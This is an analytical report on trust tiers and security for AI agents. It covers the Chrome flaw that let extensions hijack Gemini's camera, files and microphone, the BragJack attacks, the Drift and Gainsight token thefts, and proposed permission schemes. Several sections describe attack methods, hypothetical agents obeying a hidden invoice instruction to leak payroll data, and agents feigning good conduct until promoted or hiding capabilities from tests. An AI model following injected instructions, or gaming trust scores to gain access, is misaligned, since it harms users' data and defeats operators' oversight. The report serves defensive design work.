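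Customers who keep the default may still have to do some of this work. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer named oumaima had deployed an agent that couldn't call another Google service, and then couldn't tell which account the agent was running under. One reply advised contacting support, and another suggested granting the missing permission to the Google-managed account. If the second reply was right, the account lacked the permission this customer needed, even though accounts of its type could read every file in a project.

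The starting permissions of Google's newer identities point to a better compromise. An agent needs to call a model and write logs, and the permissions for this expose little of the customer's data. Google Cloud suggests granting common permissions like these to all agents in a project, and access to sensitive data one agent at a time. The customer then only has to list the agent's data sources and any other services it uses, which is much less work than listing every technical permission.

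Google could make this the default for new agents. Switching existing agents would be riskier, because some probably depend on the broad account without their owners knowing, and those would stop working. Until the default changes, a company that wants to keep the broad account can run its agents in a separate project. The account can't read files in other projects without extra permission, so it couldn't read the payroll files by default. The company would have to move the templates to the agents' project or grant access to them separately.

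## Chrome: an extension that could take over the built-in assistant

On Google Cloud, customers' agents gained some of Google's authority because they ran under an account that Google managed. Chrome had a similar problem with extensions. Until January 2026, a malicious extension with ordinary permissions could run its own code inside Gemini, Chrome's built-in assistant, and then use the assistant's access to the camera, the microphone and the computer's files (CVE-2026-0628).

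The extension was ordinary software, not an AI agent. The case is still relevant to agent tiers because the extension took over a first-party agent, which Chrome has to protect from any less trusted program, whether or not that program contains a language model. A rival could also package its agent as an extension, and the agent would then have the same limits as an ad blocker. Training Gemini to rank its instructions wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the extension didn't have to get the model to do anything.

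### Two tiers in one browser

Extensions are mostly third-party programs, and each one declares the permissions it needs. Before installation, Chrome shows the user the important ones, such as permission to read and change data on a particular site. The *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google bases Chrome, explains how the browser enforces these limits. An extension can't read files on the computer unless the user shares them or turns on a setting, and it can't read or change the browser's own pages, such as the settings page. If an update asks for more permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees.

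Within those limits, extensions rank above web pages. An extension with permission for a site can change anything on it and even remove the site's own security settings. An extension can also learn more than its declared permissions suggest. CyberInsider describes a flaw, reported in January 2026, that let an extension work out the full address of any open tab from small differences in timing, even if the extension only had permission to filter web requests.

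Some limits on extensions are only written rules. Google's web store requires an extension to contain all its own program logic, but the Chromium project acknowledges that the browser doesn't enforce this. An extension could fetch commands from a server and interpret them, and the browser can't reliably stop it. Google does review extensions, using both software and people.

The Gemini panel is in a much higher tier. Google added Gemini to Chrome in September 2025, and it opens in a side panel. It can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone, because Google wants it to see what the user sees and carry out multi-step tasks.

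### The component that the rule missed

Part of the panel is Gemini's web application, which anyone can also open in a tab. Chrome loads it from the same address, but inside an embedded component called a WebView.

Palo Alto Networks, whose researcher Gal Weizman found the flaw, explains that extensions are allowed to alter the Gemini website in a tab, much as an ad blocker alters a news site, without gaining special powers. In the panel, however, Chrome gives the same website access to the camera, files and other resources. Code that an extension adds to the site there gets that access too, so Chrome should have rejected the extension's changes.

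Chrome didn't reject the extension's changes because the rule for rejecting such changes left out WebView components. According to Weizman's summary of Chromium's explanation, quoted in The Hacker News, these components "were forgotten". The official record, NIST's *CVE-2026-0628 Detail* (2026), describes the flaw as "insufficient policy enforcement", where "policy" means an access rule, and classes it as missing authorization.

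Weizman showed that an ordinary extension could start the camera and microphone without asking the user, access local files and folders, and take screenshots of any HTTPS site. It could also turn the Gemini panel into a phishing page, which is dangerous because users have good reason to trust a panel that is part of the browser. The victim only had to install the extension and open Gemini.

This is close to the confused deputy problem, but Hardy's compiler received a request that the system could have checked against the user's authority, while in Chrome the extension's code ran as part of the assistant. The permission formula for a chain of agents would have denied access to the camera, since the extension had no right to use it. But a platform can apply the formula only if it can identify every agent in the chain, and here the panel appeared to be acting alone.

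Palo Alto Networks sells a competing browser and promotes it in the same post. NIST's record confirms that a malicious extension could insert code into a privileged page, but it doesn't mention the camera or the files. Those details come from Weizman's demonstration. Palo Alto Networks doesn't report any attacks on real users, but it says Google reproduced the conditions for the attack.

### Dates and severity

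Weizman reported the flaw on 23 November 2025, according to Google's release note, as reproduced in the forum thread *Google Chrome Stable Channel Updates*. Palo Alto Networks gives the date as 23 October, probably by mistake. TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Pushes Critical Security Update for 3B Users* dates the fix to 6 January 2026, about six weeks after the report. *CVE-2026-0628* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

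Palo Alto Networks published the details in March, which gave users two months to receive the update before attackers could read about the flaw. But the official description from January mentions only a "privileged page", so a company deciding then whether to allow the Gemini panel couldn't have learned from it that the assistant was at risk.

### A list of protected components or refusal by default

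According to Weizman, Chrome let extensions change web requests except in places that developers had marked as protected, and nobody had marked the new panel. A related rule in an older version of Chromium's source code also relies on a list of exceptions. It names the requests to hide from extensions one by one, such as those to the web store, and then exempts all WebView requests from hiding. That code doesn't establish what caused this flaw, but it shows that such a list can involve many separate decisions.

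A missing entry in a list of protected components is hard to notice because the panel still opens and the ad blocker still blocks ads. Weizman reported the gap about two months after Google added Gemini to the browser. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default because if someone forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate program stops working and its users soon report the problem, but a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed in normal use.

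Refusing access by default also breaks useful extensions. The Chromium project argues that there is very little data that extensions should never be able to see. Password managers, for example, have to handle passwords. Tab and bookmark managers need to open and close the browser's own pages, so Chromium allows this but stops them from reading or changing what is on those pages. If every extension had to wait for Google's approval before it could access anything new, many would stop working for a while, and some developers would give up.

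Much of this burden depends on what the default covers. Chrome could keep letting extensions change websites in ordinary tabs, with the user's permission, but refuse all changes to components built into the browser unless someone has approved an exception. Most extensions work on tabs and wouldn't be affected. A few might need an exception for the panel, such as a tool that reads text aloud for blind users or one that a company uses to check what its staff send to AI services. Their developers would have to ask Google, which would then decide who could build on its own assistant.

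Chromium already applies a strict rule like this to a group of pages that mostly run ChromeOS system apps. Extensions can't even open these pages, because some of the apps, such as the Linux terminal, start other systems as they load, and those systems may have security flaws.

### Why the assistant is a valuable target

Palo Alto Networks notes that attacks through extensions often attract little interest because the victim has to install something first. A powerful assistant makes them more rewarding. Using the symbols from the permission formula, let the extension's permissions be G₁ ∩ T₁ and the assistant's be G₂ ∩ T₂. An attacker who takes over the assistant gains

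(G₂ ∩ T₂) \ (G₁ ∩ T₁)

where \ means "leaving out anything also in". If the extension can already read every website, the assistant's screenshots add little, but the camera and the local files are still new. Every power that Google adds to the assistant and withholds from extensions makes this set larger. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) calls such an assistant an attractive "command broker" for attackers.

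Getting a malicious extension onto a computer is also easier than it sounds. Palo Alto Networks reports that the number of malicious extensions in web stores has grown in recent years, and that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent a harmful update to everyone who had them. An ad blocker taken over this way would probably already have had the permissions this attack required, so Chrome's check on updates that ask for more permissions wouldn't have caught it.

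In September 2026, Weizman published a broader set of attacks called BragJack. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists the affected assistants: those in Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, explains that the malicious extension gives the assistant complete instructions instead of hiding a line of text in a web page. He blames weak isolation between extensions and privileged agents. The Chrome part of BragJack is CVE-2026-0628. 窓の杜's *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026), an article on a Japanese software site, confirms that Google and Microsoft had already fixed their browsers.

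BragJack is evidence that the Chrome flaw was more than one developer's oversight. It also shows that a third-party agent can be worth attacking, since Anthropic doesn't operate Chrome.

An operator can reduce this risk by giving its assistant fewer standing permissions. For example, Chrome could let the panel read a file only after the user picked it in a window the panel doesn't control. Malicious code in the panel then couldn't read a file until the user chose one. The drawback is that the user would have to pick each file, and the assistant couldn't search a folder by itself.

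### Google's published design for Chrome's agent

Google published its security design for agents in Chrome on 8 December 2025, after Weizman's report but before the fix. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, identifies the main new threat as prompt injection from web pages. The design has several layers:

- **A critic.** A separate model checks each action that the main model proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, so a hostile page can't address it directly. The idea comes partly from CaMeL.
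- **Limits on websites.** For each task, Chrome keeps one set of sites that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. Other sites are off limits until a gating function approves them.
- **Confirmations.** The user has to approve visits to certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and any sign-in with a saved password. The model never has direct access to the passwords. The agent also tries to pause before purchases and messages.
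- **Detection.** A classifier looks for prompt injection on every page the agent reads.

These layers combine architectural enforcement with model judgement. The browser can withhold a page from the agent whatever the agent tries to do. But a version of the critic, which is a model, decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, and it can get this wrong. The confirmation for sensitive sites has the same weakness as the rule that missed the panel. It relies on a fixed list, so a small bank that isn't on the list won't trigger it.

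Google has also traded some protection for convenience. Parker writes that the balance is hard to get right on the first attempt, and that Chrome started with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act. Google planned to adjust the limits to reduce unnecessary friction.

Parker doesn't discuss extensions, and the design probably wouldn't have stopped Weizman's attack. The critic checks actions that the main model proposes, but an extension's code inside the panel could start the camera without involving the model. The critic may not help much against BragJack's method either. It compares each action with the user's goal, so if an extension supplies the goal, a harmful action can look like what the user wanted.

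By August 2026, Google was describing the same design in firmer terms. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a post for business customers, states that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker had written only that the agent would try to pause. Google may have strengthened the check in the meantime, but the post doesn't describe a change. It also states that Chrome's history now marks pages the agent visited in the background.

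Berschadski also describes two controls for organisations. An employee's agent can't open or export data that she isn't allowed to open or export, so the user's permissions (U in the formula) also apply to the agent. Administrators can also manage extensions' permissions and see warnings about risky extensions, so a company can keep most extensions off the computers where staff use Gemini. Neither Parker nor Berschadski states whether Chrome now refuses extensions access to new built-in components by default. People who use Chrome at home have to choose their extensions carefully, and Malwarebytes advises them to install as few as possible, from makers they can identify and contact.

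## Salesforce and Drift: a partner's agent whose credentials were stolen

In August 2025, thieves took data from hundreds of Salesforce customers by stealing the credentials of Drift, a partner-built AI chat agent, and using them from their own computers. In Chrome, an attacker had to get code into the assistant before using its powers, but these thieves didn't need to touch the agent. They used no prompt injection, and the theft would have worked equally well if Drift had contained no language model.

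Many companies keep their sales and customer records in Salesforce's software. Drift is an agent that talks to visitors on a company's website and turns promising conversations into sales leads in Salesforce. It belongs to Salesloft, an established Salesforce partner.

### One token for each customer

An OAuth token is a credential that lets one program use another on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. Gainsight's *‘What Can I Do Today?’*, a guide from another Salesforce partner, compares it to a hotel keycard that opens one room for the length of a stay. Programs usually receive two kinds of token. An access token gives access to the data and normally expires fairly soon. A refresh token lets the program get new access tokens, so the connection keeps working without anyone logging in again. Unless the service makes further checks, it accepts a token from anyone who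 presents it.

Drift needed a token for each company because it had to save leads even when no employee was there to log in. An administrator at each company logged in to Salesforce once and approved the connection, and Drift kept the resulting token. It also held tokens for other services, and Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among them. Anyone who got into Drift's systems could therefore reach the records of hundreds of companies without attacking any of them directly.

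### The theft

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, intruders had access between March and June 2025 to the company's GitHub account, where it keeps source code. They downloaded code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's cloud environment at AWS and took the tokens. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders got into either account. A later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, adds that the intruders used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, but doesn't explain how they obtained those tokens.

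In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google's threat intelligence group report that the thefts from Salesforce lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves first counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported the records. They used one query to request up to 10,000 support cases and another to collect employees' names, email addresses, phone numbers and last login dates.

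Google thinks the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain these because people sometimes paste a password or key into a request for help. A stolen Salesforce record could therefore lead to a break-in at another service.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports 1.5 billion exposed records, a figure that doesn't appear in Google's report or Salesloft's statements.

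The damage extended beyond Salesforce. Salesloft at first told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident didn't affect them. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was safe but that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

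Google attributes the campaign to UNC6395, its label for a group it hasn't linked to a known one. Members of a Telegram channel that used the names of several hacking groups, including ShinyHunters, claimed responsibility. Larsen told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence linking the campaign to ShinyHunters or any other known group, and that the channel's members seemed to know only what the press had reported.

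### What the review and the contract covered

Drift had a listing on AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace for partners' products. According to the *ISVforce Guide*, Salesforce's security team conducts a marketplace review by looking for vulnerabilities in the product a partner submits. The partner's contract also requires it to run a comprehensive security programme.

Such a review can establish who the partner is and how it built the product, but it can't keep an intruder out of the partner's GitHub account afterwards. In its *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023), Salesforce gives no guarantee of a partner product's security, whatever the review found. It makes customers responsible for judging that security, but few could have judged how well Salesloft protected its cloud accounts.

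The contract had no effect on what the token could access. In the permission formula for a chain of agents, Drift's grant is G₁, and the thieves received all of it because Salesforce identified them as Drift.

Salesforce and Google both say the theft didn't involve a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. That is true in the usual sense, because the platform checked each token correctly. But Salesforce could have refused many of the thieves' requests if it had tied Drift's tokens to Drift's network addresses. These requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known set of addresses.

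Giving Drift less access would also have limited what the thieves could read. A company that used Drift only to collect leads, for example, could have blocked it from reading support cases. An administrator who connected Drift through her own account, instead of a dedicated one, could easily have given it far more access than it needed.

### Cutting off access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from AppExchange. Revoking the tokens stopped the thieves. Removing the listing could only discourage new customers, because a product that is already connected works without one.

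Revoking the tokens also disconnected every legitimate user of Drift, because a token works the same way for its owner and for a thief. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, Salesforce then disabled the Drift connection altogether on 27 August and, as a precaution, disabled the connections of all other Salesloft products the next day.

There was no sign that the intruders had used Salesloft's main product, which sales teams use to manage calls and emails. Its customers still lost their connection to Salesforce for ten days, until 7 September, according to Salesloft's incident log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). During that time, calls and emails didn't appear in Salesforce, contacts didn't transfer automatically, and automated steps that relied on Salesforce data didn't run. Salesloft's forecasting tool showed old figures or none. Staff could still make calls and import contacts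 from spreadsheets. Salesloft's AI agents also kept running, but partly on customer records from before the disconnection. Salesloft had to reconcile the Salesloft and Salesforce records with each customer before it could turn synchronisation back on.

The disruption was worse for Drift's customers, who had no Drift chat agent on their websites from 5 to 16 September because Salesloft had taken the whole product offline. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's other products, it kept Drift disabled until further notice.

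Mandiant eventually confirmed that Drift and the main product ran on separate systems. If Salesforce had known this on 28 August, it might have disconnected only Drift. Partners therefore have a practical reason to keep their products separate and to be able to prove it.

Salesloft could at least cancel the OAuth tokens centrally. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed credentials that they managed themselves, and they had to find and revoke those keys one service at a time.

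### Salesforce's first limits on connected apps

A connected app is Salesforce's term for an outside program that uses its data through OAuth. In early September 2025, Salesforce began blocking connected apps that a company's administrator hadn't installed. According to its *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025), people who had already authorised one of these apps could usually keep using it, and administrators could give trusted staff a permission to bypass the block.

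These limits would not have stopped the Drift theft, because apps that were already installed kept working. They addressed a different attack, in which criminals phoned employees and persuaded them to connect a malicious app. Soliant Consulting's *Salesforce Connected App Security Changes* (2025) gives the example of a fake version of Data Loader, a tool for moving records in and out of Salesforce. Requiring an administrator's approval works well against a fake app, but it doesn't reveal when a thief is using an approved app's token.

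### Gainsight

The same kind of theft happened in November, with tokens from Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their customers. On 19 November, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's network addresses. It revoked all the tokens and temporarily removed Gainsight's products from AppExchange.

Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, later published a detailed account. Someone claiming to be the attacker had emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. Salesforce had issued the oldest in October 2017 and the newest in August 2023. The attackers tested about 250 of them on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked, then used those that did to request data between 16 and 19 November. A token could last this long because it remained valid until someone revoked or replaced it.

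Nobody has established where the tokens came from. Mandiant found no evidence in Gainsight's logs that the tokens had leaked from its systems, but the logs covered only one year, and the leak probably happened at least two years earlier. Gainsight therefore assumed, as a precaution, that it was the source.

Victim counts differ widely. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances, meaning separate customer systems. Gainsight's chief executive wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of only "a handful" of customers whose data was affected. Both could be right, since the attackers may not have used every working token to take data.

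TechRadar suggests that the Gainsight incident followed from the Drift theft. Attackers who broke into Drift could have found an old file of Gainsight tokens, but Parameswaran does not report that they did, and the newest token was two years old by then. Astrix Security found that requests in the Gainsight attack used the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which Google had listed for the Drift attack. This is weak evidence that the same attackers were responsible for both, because anyone writing a program can choose the name it reports, and Google had published this one in August.

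In both cases, whether or not the thieves were the same, the weakness was that Salesforce accepted a partner's token from a computer that didn't belong to the partner. Gainsight's tokens were also old, a problem that no review of its current software would have revealed.

### Rules for partners' tokens

Salesforce has since merged AppExchange into a larger marketplace called AgentExchange, which lists agents and connectors as well as ordinary apps. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required partners there to turn on four controls by 11 May 2026. The rules cover any partner's connected app that more than two customers use in their live systems.

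The table shows how each control would probably have affected the two thefts.

| Control | How it works | Drift | Gainsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) | The program that starts a login must prove that it is the one finishing it | No effect on tokens already issued | No effect on tokens already issued |
| Refresh token rotation | Each refresh token works only once | A stolen copy fails once Drift has used the original | Old copies fail if Gainsight has since used the originals |
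| 30-day idle timeout | A refresh token expires if nobody uses it for 30 days | Little effect on tokens in regular use | Stops tokens that had fallen out of use |
| Address allowlist | Salesforce accepts a refresh token only from the partner's listed network addresses | Refuses refresh requests from the thieves' computers | Refuses refresh requests from the thieves' computers |

Rotation can also reveal a theft. If the thief uses a refresh token first, the partner's copy stops working, and Salesforce tells partners to treat this failure as a possible sign of compromise. But an intruder who still has access to the partner's storage can copy each new token as it arrives.

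The allowlist is the strongest of the four against these two attacks, though it has gaps. It applies only when a program uses a refresh token to get a new access token, so a stolen access token works from anywhere until it expires, unless the customer has set other limits. An intruder who controls the partner's servers may also be able to send requests from an approved address.

The four measures make it harder for a thief to pass as Drift, but they don't reduce what a token can read. Salesforce still relies on the partner to limit the access it requests and on each customer's administrator to limit what they grant.

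The rules began as written requirements, since partners had to turn on the controls themselves and then declare that they had. Once a partner declares this, Salesforce locks the settings and enforces them. A partner that doesn't comply risks losing its listing or its connection. Salesforce may not have been strict about the deadline, though, since Docusign (2026), the electronic signature company, was still introducing all four controls that August.

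### What the controls cost partners

Parameswaran writes that the industry tolerated long-lived tokens because frequent expiry breaks integrations and logs people out. Rotation in particular needs careful programming, because if two parts of an agent try to refresh at the same moment, one may present a token that the other has just used up. This is likely to happen more often with agents that split a job among several workers.

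The allowlist can hold at most 256 addresses, so a partner whose agents run on constantly changing cloud servers has to send its refresh requests through a few fixed addresses. Salesforce tells partners not to turn on the allowlist for apps whose login returns to a phone app or to the user's own computer, which leaves those apps without the most useful of the four controls.

Customers also have to do some of the work. *Migration to Salesforce External Client Apps*, a notice from the sales software company Revenue.io, told administrators to install an updated package before the May deadline, or their staff would be unable to log in.

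These drawbacks are still small compared with those of narrowing access. A chat agent that only creates leads could work with very few permissions, but Salesloft's main product imports contacts, updates accounts and forecasts sales, so a token that covered only leads would disable most of it. For products like this, tying tokens to the partner's servers and replacing them often is a better choice, since neither removes any of the product's functions. Limiting how many records a token can export in an hour would also slow a thief, but the limit would have to be high enough for a legitimate first synchronisation, which may copy most of the database.

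Salesforce's published design for its own agents is stricter. Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*, an account from Salesforce's engineering team, describes tokens that carry only the permissions required, and access rules based on both the user's identity and the agent's. It gives no test results. Salesforce could offer partners the same narrow tokens for common jobs such as creating a lead, and reserve broad ones for partners that can show their products need them.

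## Tiers based on behaviour and exposure instead of builder

Drift came from an established partner with a contract and a marketplace listing, but this didn't limit what the thieves could read with its tokens. Several recent proposals give little or no weight to who built an agent. They set the agent's limits by how it has behaved so far, or by what it has read during the current task.

### The case against the builder

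An agent's behaviour can change while its builder stays the same. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* points out that an agent can be accurate on Monday and make things up on Tuesday after a new prompt or a model update.

Who built an agent is also a coarse measure of how far to trust it, because one agent can be good at some jobs and bad at others. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) therefore assigns trust to each skill separately. On the same call, a sales agent might qualify leads without supervision but only draft contract terms for a human. Prompt injection works on agents from any builder, so the risk depends heavily on what the agent is reading and what it can do next.

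Defenders of builder-based tiers can reply that the builder is often all an operator knows about an agent on its first day. A known company is also harder to fake than a new account, and the operator can sue it.

Some schemes keep the builder as one factor among several. *KYA* (2026) adds up risk points. In its example, an agent that checks identity documents gets 20 points for coming from a third party and 15 for handling personal data, and its total of 42 puts it in the medium class. If the points simply add up, the same agent built in-house would score 22 and fall in the low class, which *KYA* considers safe to run unattended in a sandbox. That seems to give the builder too much weight, since both versions would read the same documents.

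### Scoring an agent's conduct

Under AWS's graduated autonomy, an agent earns permissions through sustained good performance. The system scores each action and keeps a total from 0 to 100 over the last 50. Accuracy counts for 25 per cent, efficiency for 15, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20 each. The total determines the tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with two tools visible |
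| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write; a human approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

An agent moves up only if its score stays at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window. It moves down as soon as its score drops below its current tier, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the system detects an injection.

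The separate minimum matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. An agent with perfect marks for everything else and zero for safety would score 80, well inside the trusted tier. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, deals with the same problem by capping the total at 30 if security or certain other scores are critically low.

A gateway outside the agent enforces the tier. During probation, an access rule forbids the agent from writing, executing or deleting, and overrides any rule that permits these actions. The gateway also hides the forbidden tools from the agent. However, if the scores used to set the tier are inaccurate, the agent may get the wrong permissions.

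In April, Microsoft (2026) released an open-source toolkit with a similar scheme, which has five behavioural tiers and scores up to 1,000. An agent's score falls over time if the agent shows no recent good conduct.

### Moving a skill from description to autonomous use

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, apply tiers to each skill, a package of instructions or code, and not to the whole agent. They propose four tiers:

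1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent can read the skill's instructions.
3. The skill can act, but a user approves each action or the skill runs in a sandbox.
4. The skill acts without individual approvals, within preset permissions.

A skill that behaves reliably over several uses in the third tier can move to the fourth, and a single safety violation should demote it. Jiang and colleagues don't specify how many uses are enough or how far to demote a skill.

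To enforce the second tier, the platform has to block the agent's tools while it reads a skill's instructions, because reading them can be enough to make the agent act on them. Otherwise, the second tier gives a skill much the same power as the third. The platform also has to control promotions itself, because a skill's description could include an instruction to load the skill at a higher tier.

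Popularity is poor evidence of good behaviour. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Within weeks of the registry's launch, security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on it. Its most downloaded skill had nine vulnerabilities and ranked first because of 4,000 faked downloads.

### Removing capabilities during a task

Cloudflare's proposal, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, sets an agent's capabilities for each task without relying on its record. At the start of a task, the agent has at most the capabilities that an approved template for the task, the user's authority and the agent's own authority all allow. A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes capabilities when certain events occur, such as the agent reading protected data. The operator specifies in advance which events trigger a removal and which capabilities each one removes.

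Let C₀ be the ceiling and R(e) the capabilities that event e removes. After k events, the task can still use

C₀ \ (R(e₁) ∪ … ∪ R(eₖ))

More events can only shrink this set. If the agent needs a removed capability, someone has to authorise a new task.

In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. When the report arrives, the software that runs the agent closes the agent's routes to the payment company and to vendor support. It gives the model the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

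One ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the software blocks the attempt because the support route has closed. The agent can still post its summary, but it can't leak the account history that way because the summary has a fixed format with numbers and no free text.

Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will also block harmless work. He has no complete solution for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Alice can see revenue figures and Bob can't, the agent could leak them to Bob in a summary. Limiting the agent to what both can see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice.

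### Known, vouched for or unknown

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, bases trust on the rules that two agents share. If one organisation runs both agents, it can trust them because it knows where they came from. If several organisations have agreed to common rules, trust rests on that agreement and on whoever administers it. In an open environment, nobody vouches for an unfamiliar agent, so other agents have to verify each of its claims or act without trusting it.

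Reid and colleagues are sceptical of inferring trust from behaviour in open environments, because the evidence builds up only over repeated dealings and a hostile agent can easily manipulate it. Their objection is weaker against AWS's scheme, because AWS's gateway monitors every tool call, whereas an agent dealing with a stranger sees only what the stranger shows it.

They also treat a platform's own agent like any other participant. On a shared office suite, the operator's assistant would follow the same rules as partners' agents.

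### Two agents open the same invoice

Suppose the partner's expenses agent, installed this morning, and the operator's assistant, which has behaved well for years, both open the same invoice from an unknown supplier. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address, and both models try to follow it.

| Scheme | New partner agent | Long-used first-party assistant |
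|---|---|---|
| Graduated autonomy | Can read the invoice but can't send anything | Can send the file unless a filter catches the attempt; demotion comes afterwards |
| Skill tiers | Sees only the description of its new invoice skill, so can't use the skill yet | Can send the file if its promoted skill has permission to email outsiders |
| Agent Access Model | Loses outside email before its model sees the invoice | Same |
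| Cross-organisation framework | Should treat the invoice as untrusted; the shared rules determine its permissions | Same |

The third row assumes the operator has defined opening an outside document as an event. Silverlock's example uses protected data instead, but he would also start a task in a restricted state if nobody had classified its inputs.

The two schemes that reward good conduct restrict the newcomer but leave the assistant with full permissions while it reads a hostile document. The assistant's clean record offers little protection if the invoices it read in the past were harmless. An operator could combine the approaches by basing an agent's maximum permissions on its conduct, then reducing them whenever it reads something risky.

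AWS does cover the case where the new expenses agent asks the assistant for help. The lowest tier in a chain of agents applies to the whole request, so the assistant could not send the file on the expenses agent's behalf either.

These comparisons are based on the written designs. None of the four proposals includes test results for its own scheme, although other researchers have measured some of the components.

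### An agent with no record

AWS starts every new agent on probation, however well it did in tests. During that time, the partner's customers pay for an expenses agent that can't file their expenses. Probation also produces the wrong kind of evidence, because 50 successful reads are little help in predicting how an agent will handle a payment.

*The Agentic Company OS* partly solves this with a "shadow" level, where the agent drafts actions but never carries them out, so staff can compare its decisions with their own. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also starts by letting the agent only observe. Each promotion then requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, while demotion is automatic. Both designs provide better evidence than reading alone, but somebody has to spend time on the reviews.

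An operator can't simply give newcomers the benefit of the doubt. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes "whitewashing", in which someone with a bad record abandons an identity and starts again. If new identities are easy to create, lenient treatment of newcomers also helps cheats. Knowing who built an agent is still useful here, because a partner that has to register as a company and sign an agreement can't replace its identity as easily.

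An established partner might bring a record from another platform. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that other agents issue signed credentials for particular kinds of work, instead of a single score. But existing public records aren't a promising start. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a registry for agents on public blockchains. Most registered identities were placeholders, and people widely used fake identities to manipulate reputations on all three blockchains studied.

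Records that cost money to fake are harder to manipulate. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculated ratings from 66 million payments by agents, following links from providers that a buyer already trusted. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of those buyers' total spending. But a payment shows only that someone bought a service, so it is weak evidence that an agent will be careful with payroll files.

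Cloudflare's design largely avoids the problem by basing an agent's permissions on its task, so a new agent with an approved template can do its whole job on the first day.

### Good conduct until promotion

An agent, or whoever controls it, can behave well to earn a promotion and then exploit it. *AgentCap* (2026) tested a demotion rule that gives some idea of how quickly a platform could react. An agent's trust score t runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8. A normal action raises it to t + 0.01(1 − t), and an anomaly cuts it to 0.7t. Three anomalies in a row lower the starting score to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second, and the system confines it to a sandbox after the third.

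Across 23 settings, the rule sandboxed an agent after anywhere from one to ten anomalies, so the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With the default settings, 79 normal actions after one anomaly restore the score to 0.8, so a patient attacker's agent could misbehave once in every 80 actions indefinitely without losing write access. The rule also counts only the anomalies that the system notices.

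*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a similar rule with six levels of authority. It doesn't assign concrete permissions to those levels, so its results can't show how much damage a promoted agent could do.

Demotion limits repeated harm but doesn't undo the first theft. AWS records the state of the system before each action so that operators can reverse mistakes, but this doesn't help with leaked data. The top tier should therefore exclude any action that would do unacceptable harm if it went wrong even once. *The Agentic Company OS* requires a check on legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions, however well the agent has done elsewhere. AWS's top tier is harder to justify because it gives agents full access and audits them only afterwards.

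Testing before promotion can't rule out a deceptive agent. Reid and colleagues note that a test can show an agent has a capability, but can't prove that it lacks one it has a reason to hide. AWS mixes test cases with known answers into live work, which at least makes the tests harder for an agent to recognise.

An attacker may not need to build up a record. Thieves with Drift's tokens would have inherited Drift's score along with its access.

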